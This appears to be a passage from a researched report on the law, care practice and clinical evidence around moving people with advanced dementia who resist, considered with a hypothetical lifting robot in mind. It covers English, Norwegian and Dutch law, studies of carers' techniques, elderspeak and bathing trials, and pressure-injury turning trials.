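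The ruling probably means that DoLS no longer cover many of the people a lifting robot is meant for. As Kelly and colleagues explain, the Court held that someone so profoundly disabled that they can neither leave nor form a wish to leave is not being deprived of liberty. A woman with advanced dementia who cannot walk may fall into this group, unless she shows she objects. She would lose the independent assessors, leaving sections 5 and 6 as the main legal limits on force against her.

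### How judges have treated objections since

Judges have given repeated objection a lot of weight. In *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*, AR was a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. He had one-to-one support around the clock, and the restrictions listed included locked doors, window restrictors and physical intervention. Judge Burrows decided that he was not confined. In his summary of the new principles, reported in *AGNI* (2026) on the legal commentary website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the judge said that objection and consent "matter profoundly" and that mere acquiescence may not be enough.

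BW, a young autistic woman, had more freedom. She held the key to her own flat, could shut staff out and could sometimes go out alone. But she objected to her arrangements as loudly and as often as she could. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026), from a project whose volunteers observe hearings, reports that Judge Hilder called the case "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards, and did not consider it marginal. *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (2026), from the same project, describes another case in which a person's objections to a curfew were treated as strong evidence of deprivation of liberty.

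Between these extremes, outcomes are harder to predict. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) quotes Judge Tindal's attempt to arrange the cases along a spectrum, from a young person happy in a foster placement to a teenager strongly objecting to a secure unit. In the middle are people who object only occasionally, or who neither clearly object nor clearly consent. The case before the judge concerned TW, a care home resident who repeatedly voiced objections, but mainly to people outside the home rather than to the staff she dealt with every day.

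It is often hard to tell what a person with dementia is objecting to. The government guidance lists pushing staff away during care as a possible objection to confinement. In *The irony and the AGNI*, Preston and Preston (2026) describe a relative with Alzheimer's disease who resisted personal care in her nursing home. But an assessor attributed her resistance to her illness, not to any objection to living there, and she no longer qualified for DoLS. Her family, who had found years of assessments distressing, were relieved.

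The assessor may have been right, since someone can hate being washed and be content with the home. But a person who cannot speak may only be able to object to the home by fighting the people who work there. On the same blog, the observer Celia Kitzinger reported the case of a man in his seventies with dementia, whose local authority suggested that he might no longer be deprived of his liberty. The judge disagreed because the man objected to his placement, though the case had not finished. If a woman resists being turned, section 6 still applies, whether she objects to the nurse, the home or only the cold sheet.

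A hospital case in November 2026 concerned AB, a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability. Everyone involved agreed that a caesarean was in her best interests, and the plan was to sedate her briefly so that unfamiliar surroundings would not distress her. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) quotes the judge's view that forcible restraint, even if more than transient, does not by itself prove a deprivation of liberty. The judge also said that sedating AB for the operation might well have deprived her of her liberty if she had strongly objected to it.

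The judge also observed that AB usually expresses a preference by reacting to what is happening rather than by talking about it beforehand. The same may be true of many people with advanced dementia. If so, asking a person before turning them is not enough to establish what they want, and a carer or robot also has to watch for their reaction during the movement.

### The argument over the ruling

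The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society took part in the case and argued against the change. They said that people who lack capacity to consent to their care arrangements cannot validly consent to them. They also urged the Court to be especially careful because it did not have the facts of a real person's case before it. After losing, they called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues interim guidance on Supreme Court judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports.

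Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that staff might misunderstand people who communicate without speech. He also warned that a person might appear to consent because they depend on their carers and are afraid to say what they want. Both risks apply when someone depends on the same staff to lift them several times a day.

The justices thought the 2014 majority had misread the European Court of Human Rights, which has always weighed many factors, and that the old test had caused practical difficulties and unjust costs. On consent, they argued that disregarding everyone's views because some people struggle to express theirs sets an arbitrary threshold and leads to intrusive assessments of people who are content. They understood the wish to guarantee regular independent reviews for vulnerable people, but did not think it justified stretching the meaning of "deprivation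 of liberty".

In a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), the Court accepted that carers can overuse or abuse sedatives, restraint devices and monitoring, even in a person's own home. The Court also accepted that it can be hard to tell whether someone agrees. Its safeguard is the rule about serious doubt, which works only if those assessing the person recognise that there is doubt.

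Early evidence on how authorities are applying the ruling is mixed. The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run but has told staff to refer borderline cases for now. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (2026) quotes a lawyer for one person at the centre of a case, who told the court that councils were trying to end proceedings inappropriately. This is an advocate's claim rather than a count of cases. In AR's case, Judge Burrows worried that if judges compare every placement with a prison cell, they may overlook a highly restrictive regime because it has no bars on the windows and staff call it a home.

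### The United States, Norway and the Netherlands

In the United States, federal regulations give residents the right to refuse treatment in nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Residents also have the right to be free from physical restraint that staff use for discipline or convenience and that is not required to treat a medical symptom. Where restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive option for the shortest time. If a court has found a resident incompetent, a representative exercises the resident's rights to the extent the court allows, and must consider the resident's wishes.

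Official guidance for nursing home inspectors lists holding a resident down during care they are refusing as an example of physical restraint. Under the same guidance, a representative cannot authorise restraint for the convenience of staff. The underlying regulations also require homes to prevent avoidable pressure injuries, so a home can face criticism both for turning a resident by force and for failing to turn them. Like section 6 of the English Act, the regulations do not give a procedure for deciding in advance whether to override a refusal. Much of that depends on state law.

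In Norway, Chapter 4A of the Patients' and Users' Rights Act applies when a patient cannot consent to health care, including nursing, and resists it. Staff must first try to win the patient's trust, unless that would obviously be pointless. If the patient still resists, or staff know that this is very likely, they can go ahead only if doing nothing could cause significant harm to the patient's health. The care must also be necessary and proportionate, and clearly the best solution for the patient overall. In judging that, staff must consider how strongly the patient resists and whether the patient may soon regain the ability to consent.

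In Norway, the responsible health professional makes a formal decision, which the patient or a relative can challenge before the state's regional supervisory authority. A Norwegian nurse who expects the woman to resist each time she is turned therefore needs a recorded decision, whereas an English nurse may rely on her own reasonable belief each time. The requirement to build trust would also rule out a robot that tightened its grip at the first "no".

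The Dutch Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*), in force since 2020, covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability. It treats care as involuntary if the client resists it, even if their representative has agreed. Staff may use involuntary care only to prevent serious harm, and only if nothing less intrusive would work. Turning the woman while she resists would most likely count as involuntary care, since it restricts her movement or makes her do something she does not want.

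Before making involuntary care part of a care plan, Dutch staff have to discuss alternatives with a colleague from another discipline. A designated professional then reviews the plan. The involuntary care can last up to three months at first, and to continue it, staff have to bring in people who are not involved in the client's care. Emergencies have a shorter procedure. These rules protect the woman more than section 6 does, but they take more staff time, and the plan may no longer fit her fears two months after it is written.

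### The disability convention

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea, which underlies much of this law, that someone else may decide for a person who fails a test of mental capacity. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In a 2014 general comment, the Committee distinguished legal capacity (the standing to hold rights and make decisions that count in law) from mental capacity (a person's decision-making skills). It argued that tests like the one in the English Act discriminate against disabled people by taking away their legal capacity because their mental capacity is limited.

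The Committee wants states to replace substituted decisions with support for the person's own decisions. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests. A nurse following this approach would look to the woman's gestures, habits and family for evidence of what she wants. If all the evidence suggested that she wanted to stay on her left side, the nurse would leave her there.

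Defenders of capacity law reply that the Convention does not go that far. Article 12 calls for safeguards to ensure that measures are proportionate, last as short a time as possible and are regularly reviewed. They infer that the drafters expected some decisions to be made on a person's behalf, although the Committee reads the safeguards as applying to support for the person's own decisions. The Committee's comments are authoritative but do not bind national courts. When Norway and the Netherlands ratified the Convention, they declared that they understood it to permit decisions on a person's behalf as a last resort. In *A.-M.V. v Finland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the Convention and still accepted that a guardian could overrule a man with an intellectual disability about where he lived.

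There is also the practical objection that a person's will and her present preference can conflict. The woman may have looked after her health and dreaded pain all her life, yet now refuse to be turned because she believes there is no floor on that side of the bed. Someone has to decide which to follow, and that is much the same kind of substituted decision that the Committee wants to abolish.

The two approaches would often lead to the same care, since an English nurse also has to consider the woman's wishes and look for a less restrictive option. They differ most when her wishes are clear and following them would injure her. The English Act then allows a nurse to override her refusal if the force is necessary and proportionate, but in the Committee's view her disability cannot justify doing so.

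## What do nurses and care workers do when a person resists, and what works?

The law limits the use of force, but much of a good nurse's skill is in avoiding the need for it. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) draws on 71 sources and interviews with 15 people, including carers, professionals and one person with dementia. The tactics it collects come mostly from washing, dressing and meals, but a nurse might use them, in order, to approach the woman at the bed rail.

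### Before and during the turn

The nurse prepares before she mentions turning the woman. If the woman's hip is sore, the nurse gives her pain relief early enough for it to work before the turn. She checks that the woman has her glasses and hearing aid, and puts the pillows and sliding sheet within reach. She knocks, approaches from the front, says who she is and chats for a minute, so that the woman has met her before hearing about the task.

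Then she explains the turn in one short sentence, gives the woman time to understand, and asks whether she minds. She might offer a small choice, such as which pillow goes behind her back. She gives the woman something firm to hold so that she can let go of the rail and still have a grip. She also names each step before doing it, so the woman can refuse one step without fighting the whole turn.

A nurse can build trust and give a person a sense of control by stopping when the person says stop, according to Backhouse and colleagues. They also recommend eye contact, except while the person is refusing, presumably because a steady gaze can then feel like a threat.

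After a pause, the nurse tries a different approach. She could tilt the woman only partway or let her start the roll herself. A colleague the woman likes could try instead, or the nurse could leave and come back in half an hour. Meanwhile, she can ask the woman's daughter or the night staff what usually works.

Carers disagree about how fast to work. Most of the carers Backhouse and colleagues interviewed wanted care to go at the person's own pace, but one home care worker said some people allow only one quick attempt. Another professional thought carers rarely need to hurry if they have done everything else well. The case for going slowly is stronger when turning someone in bed than when changing a pad, because a fast movement can set off the stiffening of paratonia.

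### When nothing works

If the woman still refuses and the full turn can wait, a small tilt or a better mattress may be enough for the night. The nurse should also ask a senior nurse or doctor to check again for pain, delirium or a new illness. If she refuses repeatedly, staff should meet with the family and write a plan so that each shift doesn't repeat the same argument.

Force is the last resort, and the law sets conditions on its use. In good practice, staff agree beforehand who will hold the woman, who will talk to her and what would make them stop. Afterwards they record what they did and look for a way to avoid using force next time.

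Carers disagree about whether pressure short of force is acceptable. Backhouse and colleagues found a good deal of evidence that people sometimes accept care because they feel obliged to, after coaxing, firm commands or restraint. Some interviewees found this unacceptable, while others thought a firm command could be a last resort, and less restrictive than sedation or holding someone down. The researchers left obligation out of their recommended model, partly because pressure might work once but make the person distrust the carer the next time.

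### What carers describe doing

Carers describe most of this sequence, along with some departures from it. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* draws on interviews with 12 care assistants from six English care homes and 20 family carers, all helping someone with advanced dementia. One care assistant described a man sitting in wet clothes who would have fought violently if staff had tried to change him. They left him, although it upset them, and he later let them change him.

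One daughter had learned to time care skilfully, getting her mother changed before she fell into a deep sleep in the evening, because her mother woke confused and shouted. But she also said she carried on dressing her mother through her complaints unless they became really forceful, since undressing her again would be harder. Another daughter cut her mother's nails as fast as she could while her mother protested that it hurt.

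These two were the only family carers in the study who regularly continued despite resistance, and the researchers did not describe any care assistant doing so. But paid staff had more reason to keep quiet about it, and people who knowingly use force are unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Care assistants could also hand over to a colleague, which most relatives can't do. They work in pairs when using a hoist, and one pair had agreed that only one of them would talk, because two sets of instructions were too much for the man they were helping.

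Nurses who visit people at home have fewer colleagues to call on. Gjellestad, Oksholm and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomy conquers all*, interviewed 18 Norwegian home nurses, who said that they should not and could not use force. Instead, they sat down, talked and led up to the shower gradually. They often settled for less care than they thought the person needed, and one patient had not showered for over a year.

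The same nurses described what the researchers call grey areas. They had washed people by force after finding them soiled, because leaving them seemed worse, and it seems they sometimes forced people from chair to bed at night for the same reason. They had also used sedatives to reduce resistance before chair-to-bed transfers. They seldom recorded any of this as coercion, perhaps because the word made them think of dragging someone into an ambulance.

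Norway's formal procedure for overriding a refusal looks stricter than England's, but these nurses hardly used it. They believed that only the patient's general practitioner could decide on force, although Norwegian law allows a nurse to be the responsible professional. They also did not usually assess capacity, because they expected to act the same way whatever the result. Both gaps matter for a robot that has to wait for an authorised decision, because there may be nobody who believes they can make it.

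Time was the other obstacle. The nurses estimated that a visit to a person who resists takes about 45 minutes on average. One nurse described a list of 15 patients, six of whom might resist help in the morning. At that rate, those six visits would take four and a half hours.

### On hospital wards

Interviews depend on what carers remember and are willing to admit. *Routines of resistance*, by Featherstone, Northcott and Bridges, instead draws on about 680 hours of watching staff at work on ten wards in five hospitals in England and Wales. The researchers counted 1,052 episodes of resistance by people with dementia, or about three every two hours. Every patient with dementia they observed resisted at some point. The count is broad, since it includes refusing food and trying to stand up, and most individual encounters passed without trouble.

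Staff always asked permission before washing or changing a patient, but then typically started straight away and carried on whether or not the patient had agreed. When a patient said no, staff acknowledged it but tended to remind them what the ward expected. A robot could easily do the same by asking politely and then moving the person whatever the answer.

Staff also judged resistance by whether the person might fall. A 94-year-old man with a broken hip shook his bed rail and moaned while a nurse continued her medication round, apparently because the rail kept him safely in bed. On another ward, a frail woman had been trying to get up for about four hours when two health care assistants drew the curtain around her. The observer heard her shout at them to get off her hands. When the curtain opened, a blanket held her tightly in the bed. One of the assistants later cried in a side room.

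*Refusal and resistance to care by people living with dementia* (Featherstone, Northcott and colleagues, 2019) traces most resistance to the way wards organise and deliver care. Fixed rounds for meals, medicines and washing left staff little time to wait. They repeated instructions and raised their voices, and patients resisted more. The next shift then began the same round again. The researchers had no ward without fixed rounds for comparison, so they could not measure how much resistance the timetable caused. Their observations still suggest that a robot turning thirty people on a fixed schedule would meet more refusals than one that could come back later.

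### How often does care go ahead anyway?

There is no good figure for how often carers turn or transfer someone who is resisting. Most published percentages cover the resistance but not what the carer did next. For example, *Family Connect* (2023), a University of Iowa handout for families, reports disruptive, agitated or resistive behaviour during bathing in 41–73% of people in care facilities. Another common estimate, for hitting, kicking, screaming and similar behaviour by residents with dementia, is 20–40%.

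An American bathing programme estimates on its website that hundreds of thousands of people with dementia are bathed against their will each day. This is a campaigner's estimate, not a count. Gjellestad and colleagues report that estimates of forced care at home vary widely between studies. In one study they cite, general practitioners requested involuntary treatment most often (47%), while nurses mostly carried it out (81%).

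Records are unlikely to fill the gap. Northcott, Featherstone and Mwale (2025), in *The use of restrictive practice in the care of people*, reported on 225 days of observation on nine English wards. They found some form of hidden, unrecorded restraint in the care of every patient with dementia. Their definition includes staff attitudes and ward routines as well as physical holds, which partly explains why the figure is so high. But they also judged hospital data on restraint to be poor. If a robot logged every movement it carried out despite resistance, its record might look worse than that of the staff it replaced simply because the robot's record was complete.

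### Changing how staff talk

Elderspeak, or baby talk directed at older people, is one of the few causes of resistance that researchers have tried to remove in a randomised trial. *Developing and Testing Remote Implementation for the Changing Talk Online (CHATO)* (Coleman, Hein and colleagues, 2022) reports that nursing home residents are twice as likely to resist care when staff use elderspeak as when staff speak normally. That comparison doesn't show which comes first, since a carer may use elderspeak because someone is already upset.

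Changing Talk is a course of three one-hour classes that teaches staff to notice elderspeak and replace it. *Mealtime interactions between nursing home staff and residents with dementia* (Liu, Jao and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of the main trial, which ran in Kansas from 2011 to 2014. Researchers randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to the training or a waiting list. They recruited 127 staff and 83 residents with dementia, selecting residents who staff had reported resisted care, and filmed staff and residents during daily care.

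Coleman and colleagues report that elderspeak and resistance both fell after the training and were still lower three months later. Resistance fell more where elderspeak had fallen more, which supports the idea that the wording itself made a difference. Across several studies, elderspeak made up between 35% and 58% of staff members' talk on average.

Getting staff to finish the course is difficult. In a pilot of an online version in seven homes, 150 of the 237 staff who took part finished, and 130 passed the final test. A national trial followed, but two reports from it in 2025 cover how homes ran the training and what inspectors found, not whether residents resisted less. In *Adapting Education on Elderspeak Communication for Formal Caregivers in the Hospital Setting*, Shaw and Buchheit (2024) tested a course adapted for hospitals on 57 nursing staff. The staff became more confident, but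 the pilot did not measure patients' behaviour.

It is less clear which words staff should avoid. Changing Talk discourages "we" where the carer means "you", yet Backhouse and colleagues list "shall we?" and "let's" as ways to make care feel shared. Care assistants often say they "just" need to do something, to make it sound small, but "just" is also typical of elderspeak.

García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, argues that these features do most harm in combination. Short, simple sentences can help people understand, but they sound insulting when spoken in a sing-song voice with "sweetie" at the end. In García's example from a British hospital ward, a carer told a patient that "we just have to use the sliding sheet" and asked if that was all right, and the patient agreed. In another exchange, a patient swore and said the carer was hurting them, and the carer replied that they were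 nearly finished. The patient was asking the carer to stop, so better wording would not have solved the problem.

### Changing the task

The best-known bathing trials changed how staff washed people as well as how they spoke to them. *Bathing Without a Battle*, an American training programme, teaches staff to adapt the bath to the person, for example by washing someone in bed with warm towels instead of taking them to a shower room.

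The original trial, published in 2004, involved about 70 residents in 15 nursing homes. According to *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention*, by Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, aggressive behaviour in the trial fell by 53% with a person-centred shower, 60% with a towel bath and 7% in the control group.

Those figures are changes within each group. NICE's *Dementia* (2017), the evidence review for England's clinical guideline, compared the groups with each other and found weaker evidence of a benefit. Residents who had the person-centred shower spent 8.9 percentage points less of the time agitated or aggressive than those who had usual care, but the margin of error ran from 23.4 points less to 5.6 points more. For the towel bath, the difference was 11.2 points less, with a range from 23.9 less to 1.5 more. Both ranges include no effect, and NICE rated the evidence as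 low quality. The trial was probably too small to show whether either method reduces agitation and aggression more than usual care does.

Gozalo and colleagues then tested the programme under more ordinary conditions in six New York nursing homes between 2009 and 2011. Trainers taught a few staff in each home, who taught the rest. Three homes, chosen at random, started first and the other three followed. Observers who did not know which homes had received the training watched 240 residents being bathed and recorded, for each half-minute, behaviour such as hitting, shouting or protesting.

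Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, the share of bath time with any such behaviour fell from 21.2% to 17.3%, a relative drop of 18.6%. Most of the drop was in verbal behaviour. Physical behaviour fell from 5.1% to 3.4% of bath time, which could be chance. The main analysis compared each resident before and after the training, so other changes in the homes may have contributed. It therefore remains unclear whether the training reduces physical behaviour, which matters more than verbal behaviour for a robot that lifts people because a sudden shove during a transfer could cause a fall.

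Staff spent an average of a minute and a half less on each bath, partly because bed baths became much quicker. Slowing down and returning later may still take extra time, but adapting the task to the person can save some of it.

In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) object to the programme's aims. They analysed its training video, which its makers had sent to more than 15,000 American nursing homes, and concluded that it treats cleanliness as non-negotiable and refusal as a fault of technique, a discomfort or a symptom to overcome, never as a reason not to bathe. On this view, persuasion is not much of an alternative to force if the carer has already decided that the person will be bathed.

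Their argument exposes a weakness in all these trials. Resistance may fall because staff respect people's wishes or because staff get better at steering them. Heavy sedation would reduce it too. In the New York homes, the number of residents on antipsychotic drugs fell from 29 to 20 of the 101 with complete records, so these drugs are unlikely to explain the result there. Even so, a robot's designers could not take a fall in resistance as proof that people were willing to be moved.

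### What seems to make people accept care

Backhouse and colleagues concluded that the successful tactics work because people with dementia accept care when they trust the carer and feel safe. Seven other conditions contribute to this: a friendly connection, comfort, a sense of control, care that feels manageable, attention to unmet needs, working together, and interest in the activity or in something else, such as a song.

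More than 50 sources supported the role of connection, 40 to 50 supported each of comfort, control, manageable care and engagement, and about 20 supported each of working together and meeting needs. These totals measure how often sources described a mechanism, not how strongly it affects refusal. Only 15 sources reported evidence of effectiveness, and the reviewers rated only six as highly rigorous.

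The support may also be weakest for the people a lifting robot would serve. Some interviewees thought that control, working together, manageable care and engagement depend on how much a person can still understand. One husband said he decided for his wife because a choice no longer helped her. A care home worker disagreed and thought carers could give some control at any stage, for example by telling the person what was about to happen. With a woman who has advanced dementia, carers may have to rely more on comfort and familiarity than on explanation.

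### What a robot could copy

Pausing is the easiest part for a robot to copy. Before it has taken any of the woman's weight, it could stop when she says "no", move back and try again in half an hour, without the irritation that a nurse with five more people to turn might feel. But if a care home has one robot for thirty residents, the robot will also be on a timetable and may not be able to wait. Once the woman is partly off the bed, the robot would have to bring her back to a supported position before stopping.

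A robot could easily use short sentences, a level tone and the person's name, and do so reliably at any hour without taking a training course. Software can already check some aspects of wording. In *FEASIBILITY AND ACCURACY OF A POINT-OF-CARE COMMUNICATION FEEDBACK APP*, Williams, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested an app that analyses recordings of staff for terms of endearment. The Changing Talk trial showed that people resist less when human carers speak to them as adults, but the same words from a robot might be less reassuring, or frightening.

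Choosing when to give care depends on the person's mood as well as the time of day. A robot could record that a woman accepts being turned in bed after tea but fights it at dusk, and schedule turns accordingly. Carers also judge a person's mood at the door and, if it seems wrong, leave before offering care the person might refuse. A robot would have to detect that mood to do the same.

Every strategy that the English carers described depended on knowing the person. A robot with good notes might have more information about the woman than a hospital nurse who sees her twice a shift. But notes hold only what someone noticed and wrote down. The care assistants' knowledge was partly a relationship, which let them joke with a resident or be firm without frightening him, and notes could not give a robot that relationship with the woman.

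The evidence on touch comes only from human carers. They stroke hair, hold a hand, or guide a movement and let the person finish it. One carer held the hand of the 83-year-old woman with paratonia during the slower turn. If a robot comforted her with one arm while turning her with the other, the reassurance and the force would come from the same body.

The robot's equivalent of swapping carers is to hand over to a human. That would help if the woman objects to the robot and not to being turned, but it works only if someone is free to come. The arrangement closest to present practice would pair the robot with a carer. The robot would do the lifting without speaking, while the carer holds the woman's hand, talks to her and can stop the movement. This would reduce strain on the carer's back and free one colleague, but it would not let the woman move when no carer is available.

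## What harm comes from waiting, and what harm from using force?

When a person resists, most of what a good nurse does takes time, and a robot that did the same would often leave the person lying there for another half hour. Whether that is safe depends on why the person needs to be moved. Waiting half an hour to be turned in bed is usually harmless, but a person with a blocked airway may be harmed by a delay of thirty seconds.

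### How a pressure injury forms

When a person lies still, their weight squeezes skin, fat and muscle between bone and mattress. This can kill cells in four ways, according to *Pressure Ulcers/Injuries* (2025), a chapter of the international clinical guideline from the European Pressure Ulcer Advisory Panel and its American and Pacific counterparts. Squeezed blood vessels carry less oxygen to the tissue. Squeezed lymph vessels, which close more easily than blood vessels, stop draining waste from it. When the pressure comes off, the returning blood releases the waste all at once, which can cause inflammation. Severe squeezing can also damage cells directly, probably by making their membranes leak.

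Direct damage can start within minutes if the tissue is badly deformed, though researchers have seen this mainly in muscle and fat. Lack of blood damages tissue more slowly, and in animals it may take more than 90 minutes to change the cells. Neither figure is a safe limit for a person, because tolerance varies with age, nutrition, illness and the shape of the bones, and nobody can predict an exact threshold. An injury can also begin beneath skin that is intact and looks healthy.

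At least one in nine American nursing home residents gets a pressure injury, according to *TEAM-UP for quality*, the published plan for a trial of turning intervals. The plan links these injuries to chronic wounds, amputations, infections and early deaths.

### The trials of turning intervals

Nurses have traditionally turned people every two hours. Two large trials tested whether nurses could wait longer now that many nursing homes have high-density foam mattresses, which spread the body's weight better than sprung ones.

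*Preventing Pressure Ulcers* (Bergstrom, Horn and colleagues, 2012) reports the TURN trial (Turning for Ulcer Reduction), which randomly assigned 967 residents of 27 American and Canadian nursing homes to be turned every two, three or four hours for three weeks. The analysis covered the 942 who started on their schedule. Their average age was 85, and nearly three-quarters had dementia. Assessors who did not know the schedules checked everyone's skin weekly. Nineteen residents developed a pressure injury, almost always a superficial one.

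For four weeks, TEAM-UP (Turn Everyone And Move for Ulcer Prevention) assigned each nursing home a single interval for turning its residents. Three homes used each interval. Residents wore chest sensors, and screens showed staff who was due to be turned. *Effect of Varying Repositioning Frequency on Pressure Injury Prevention* (2022) reports that none of the 992 residents in the analysis developed a new pressure injury.

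The table shows the share of people with a new pressure injury at each interval. It also includes an older trial by Defloor and colleagues, which Bergstrom and colleagues summarise.

| Trial and mattress | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN, high-density foam | 8 of 321 (2.5%) | 2 of 326 (0.6%) | 9 of 295 (3.1%) | – |
| TEAM-UP, 7-inch high-density foam | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
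| Defloor, standard mattress | 9 of 63 (14%) | 14 of 58 (24%) | – | – |
| Defloor, viscoelastic foam | – | – | 2 of 66 (3%) | 10 of 63 (16%) |

The low figure for three hours in TURN may well be chance, since there is no obvious reason why three hours would be safer than both two and four. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 in the results; the summary gives 0.68, which does not fit the counts). The counts for two and four hours alone are compatible with anything from about two fewer injuries per hundred residents at four hours to about three more. So TURN makes a large increase in risk at four hours unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one.

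TEAM-UP is harder to interpret. The same homes had an injury rate of 5.24% before the four-week trial, but that figure came from records covering up to a year. Staff also kept to the two-hour schedule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the four-hour one, so the schedules the groups actually followed differed less than planned.

*Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* (2025), another chapter of the international guideline, suggests turning most people at risk every two or three hours if they have a suitable mattress. It advises against routinely extending the interval to four, five or six hours. In the five trials behind that advice, 56 of 1,525 people turned every two hours developed a pressure injury, compared with 67 of 1,518 turned less often. The difference could be due to chance, and the guideline rates the evidence as very low certainty. No trial has compared turning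 people with not turning them, because leaving them unturned would be unethical.

### A delay of 15, 30 or 120 minutes

None of these trials tested a single late turn, so we can only infer what they mean for one refusal. In TURN, a turn counted as on time if staff did it within 30 minutes of the scheduled time, so an occasional delay of 15 or 30 minutes is within the trial's normal variation. If the woman at the bed rail has intact skin and a good foam mattress, waiting that long probably adds very little risk.

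The effect of a 120-minute delay depends on the schedule. If she is due a turn every two hours, the delay leaves her in one position for four hours, as a third of the TURN residents routinely were for three weeks. If she is due a turn every four hours, it leaves her there for six, and in Defloor's trial the injury rate at six hours was about five times the rate at four. A robot therefore needs to track when the pressure last came off her hip, as well as how late the turn is.

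The person may have moved a little by herself while the robot waited. The second part of *Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* describes sensor systems, like the one in TEAM-UP, that postpone the next turn when a person has shifted enough. But the sensors can miss small movements, and some people with cognitive impairment take them off.

These estimates do not hold for everyone. Both trials excluded people who already had a pressure injury and those at the highest risk, who score below 10 on the Braden scale. This common checklist covers mobility, moisture, nutrition and similar factors, with lower scores meaning higher risk. TEAM-UP also excluded people with paranoia, some of whom would probably have refused a turn as well as the sensor. The American homes in TURN had above-average ratings, so the results may not apply to a home with worn-out mattresses and too few staff to check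 people's skin.

Even a short delay may matter for someone who has an open sore, or whose skin is already red or painful where she has been lying. The guideline also advises smaller, more frequent shifts for critically ill people with poor circulation. It recommends offering dying people whatever interval between shifts suits their comfort and goals, as long as they know the risk.

### From a fire to lunch

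In a fire, staff may have only seconds or minutes to get someone out. A blocked airway is as urgent, because the brain begins to suffer damage within minutes without oxygen. A trial of delay would be unethical in either case, and it isn't needed, because a skin tear is clearly a lesser harm than death. But the urgency doesn't mean that the robot should move the person. If a woman chokes while a robot is holding her, the robot can probably do the most good by calling for help, lowering her to the nearest safe support and letting go, so that someone trained can reach her.

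When a person is slipping from a chair, the robot has even less time, perhaps a second or two. Steadying her can prevent a broken hip, and there is no time to ask first. Once she is steady, the emergency is over. She may have been trying to get up, and pushing her back into the seat is a separate act that she can refuse.

A person who is soiled can usually wait longer, though stool irritates skin faster than urine. TURN offers some indirect evidence, because staff checked residents' pads when they turned them. Some people in the four-hour group may therefore have lain in a wet pad for up to four hours, yet that group developed about as many pressure injuries as the two-hour group. The number of wet pads did not predict injury either. But the study counted pressure injuries, not rashes or discomfort, so it provides little evidence about how long a person can safely lie in stool. A short wait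 for a familiar carer is reasonable in most cases, but leaving someone soiled until the next round is not.

A turn that is due can usually wait half an hour or more, within the limits already described. Getting up for lunch has no medical deadline, so if the woman wants to stay in bed today, someone can bring her a tray.

Staying in bed every day is a greater concern than staying in bed once. *Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* pools 12 studies of programmes that got patients moving early. In these studies, 5.2% of patients in the programmes developed a pressure injury, compared with 6.9% of the others. Patients in the programmes also had fewer blood clots and less pneumonia. The programmes combined exercise with getting up, so the figures don't show how much harm comes from staying in bed once, but they are a good reason to find out why someone has refused to get up all week.

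Returning to bed can be more urgent than getting up. Sitting puts most of the body's weight on a small area, and *Seating Considerations in Pressure Injury Prevention* (2025), from the same guideline, advises that older adults who cannot shift their own weight should at first sit out of bed for no more than two hours at a time. In the one trial behind this advice, 2 of 30 older people with a two-hour limit developed a pressure injury, compared with 17 of 27 without one. The trial was small, had a high risk of bias and involved people recovering from orthopaedic surgery, so the true difference may be much smaller. Even so, before a robot seats a patient for lunch, its operators should make sure that a human helper will be free if the patient refuses to go back to bed.

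### Injuries from moving someone who resists

Assigning people to forced handling in a trial would be unethical, so the evidence on its harms comes mainly from counts of injuries among all residents, whatever the cause, and from writing on restraint in general.

Skin tears are probably the most common injury. Skin thins in old age, and a hand gripping a forearm can pull the top layer away from the layer beneath. *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* quotes the current international definition, which includes patient handling as a cause. The review also cites a pooled incidence of 11.0%, though rates vary widely between settings.

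*Development and Validation of the Content of a Mobile Digital Board-Game Application* summarises LeBlanc and colleagues' 2021 study of 380 residents in four Ontario care homes. At the start, 20.8% had a skin tear, and 18.9% developed a new one within four weeks. The risk was slightly higher among people who needed help with daily activities or behaved aggressively. *Development of a multivariable prognostic prediction model for skin tears* found new tears in 19 of 101 nursing home residents after 12 weeks.

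By comparison, 2% of TURN residents developed a pressure injury in three weeks. These figures are hard to compare directly because the homes were different, many skin tears have nothing to do with handling, and a deep pressure injury is far worse than a typical tear. But if a woman has intact skin and a good mattress, rolling her while she fights may well be more likely to injure her skin than letting her lie there for another half hour.

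Fractures are rarer, and there is no reliable rate for them during resisted care. Bones that have not carried weight for years can break under a modest twist, and a person who grips a rail while someone rolls her adds to the twist. A fracture could also contribute to the pressure injury that the turn was meant to prevent. Among the high-risk residents in TURN, those with a fracture diagnosis had nearly seven times the odds of a pressure injury, but the estimate is very uncertain because only six people in that group developed one.

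Falls during resisted transfers are also poorly recorded. In the early mobilisation research, 3.3% of patients in the programmes fell, compared with 1.9% of those receiving usual care, but the margin of error included the possibility of no increase. Those figures cover every kind of getting up, mostly by people who were presumably willing. A struggling person shifts her weight suddenly, so her risk is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

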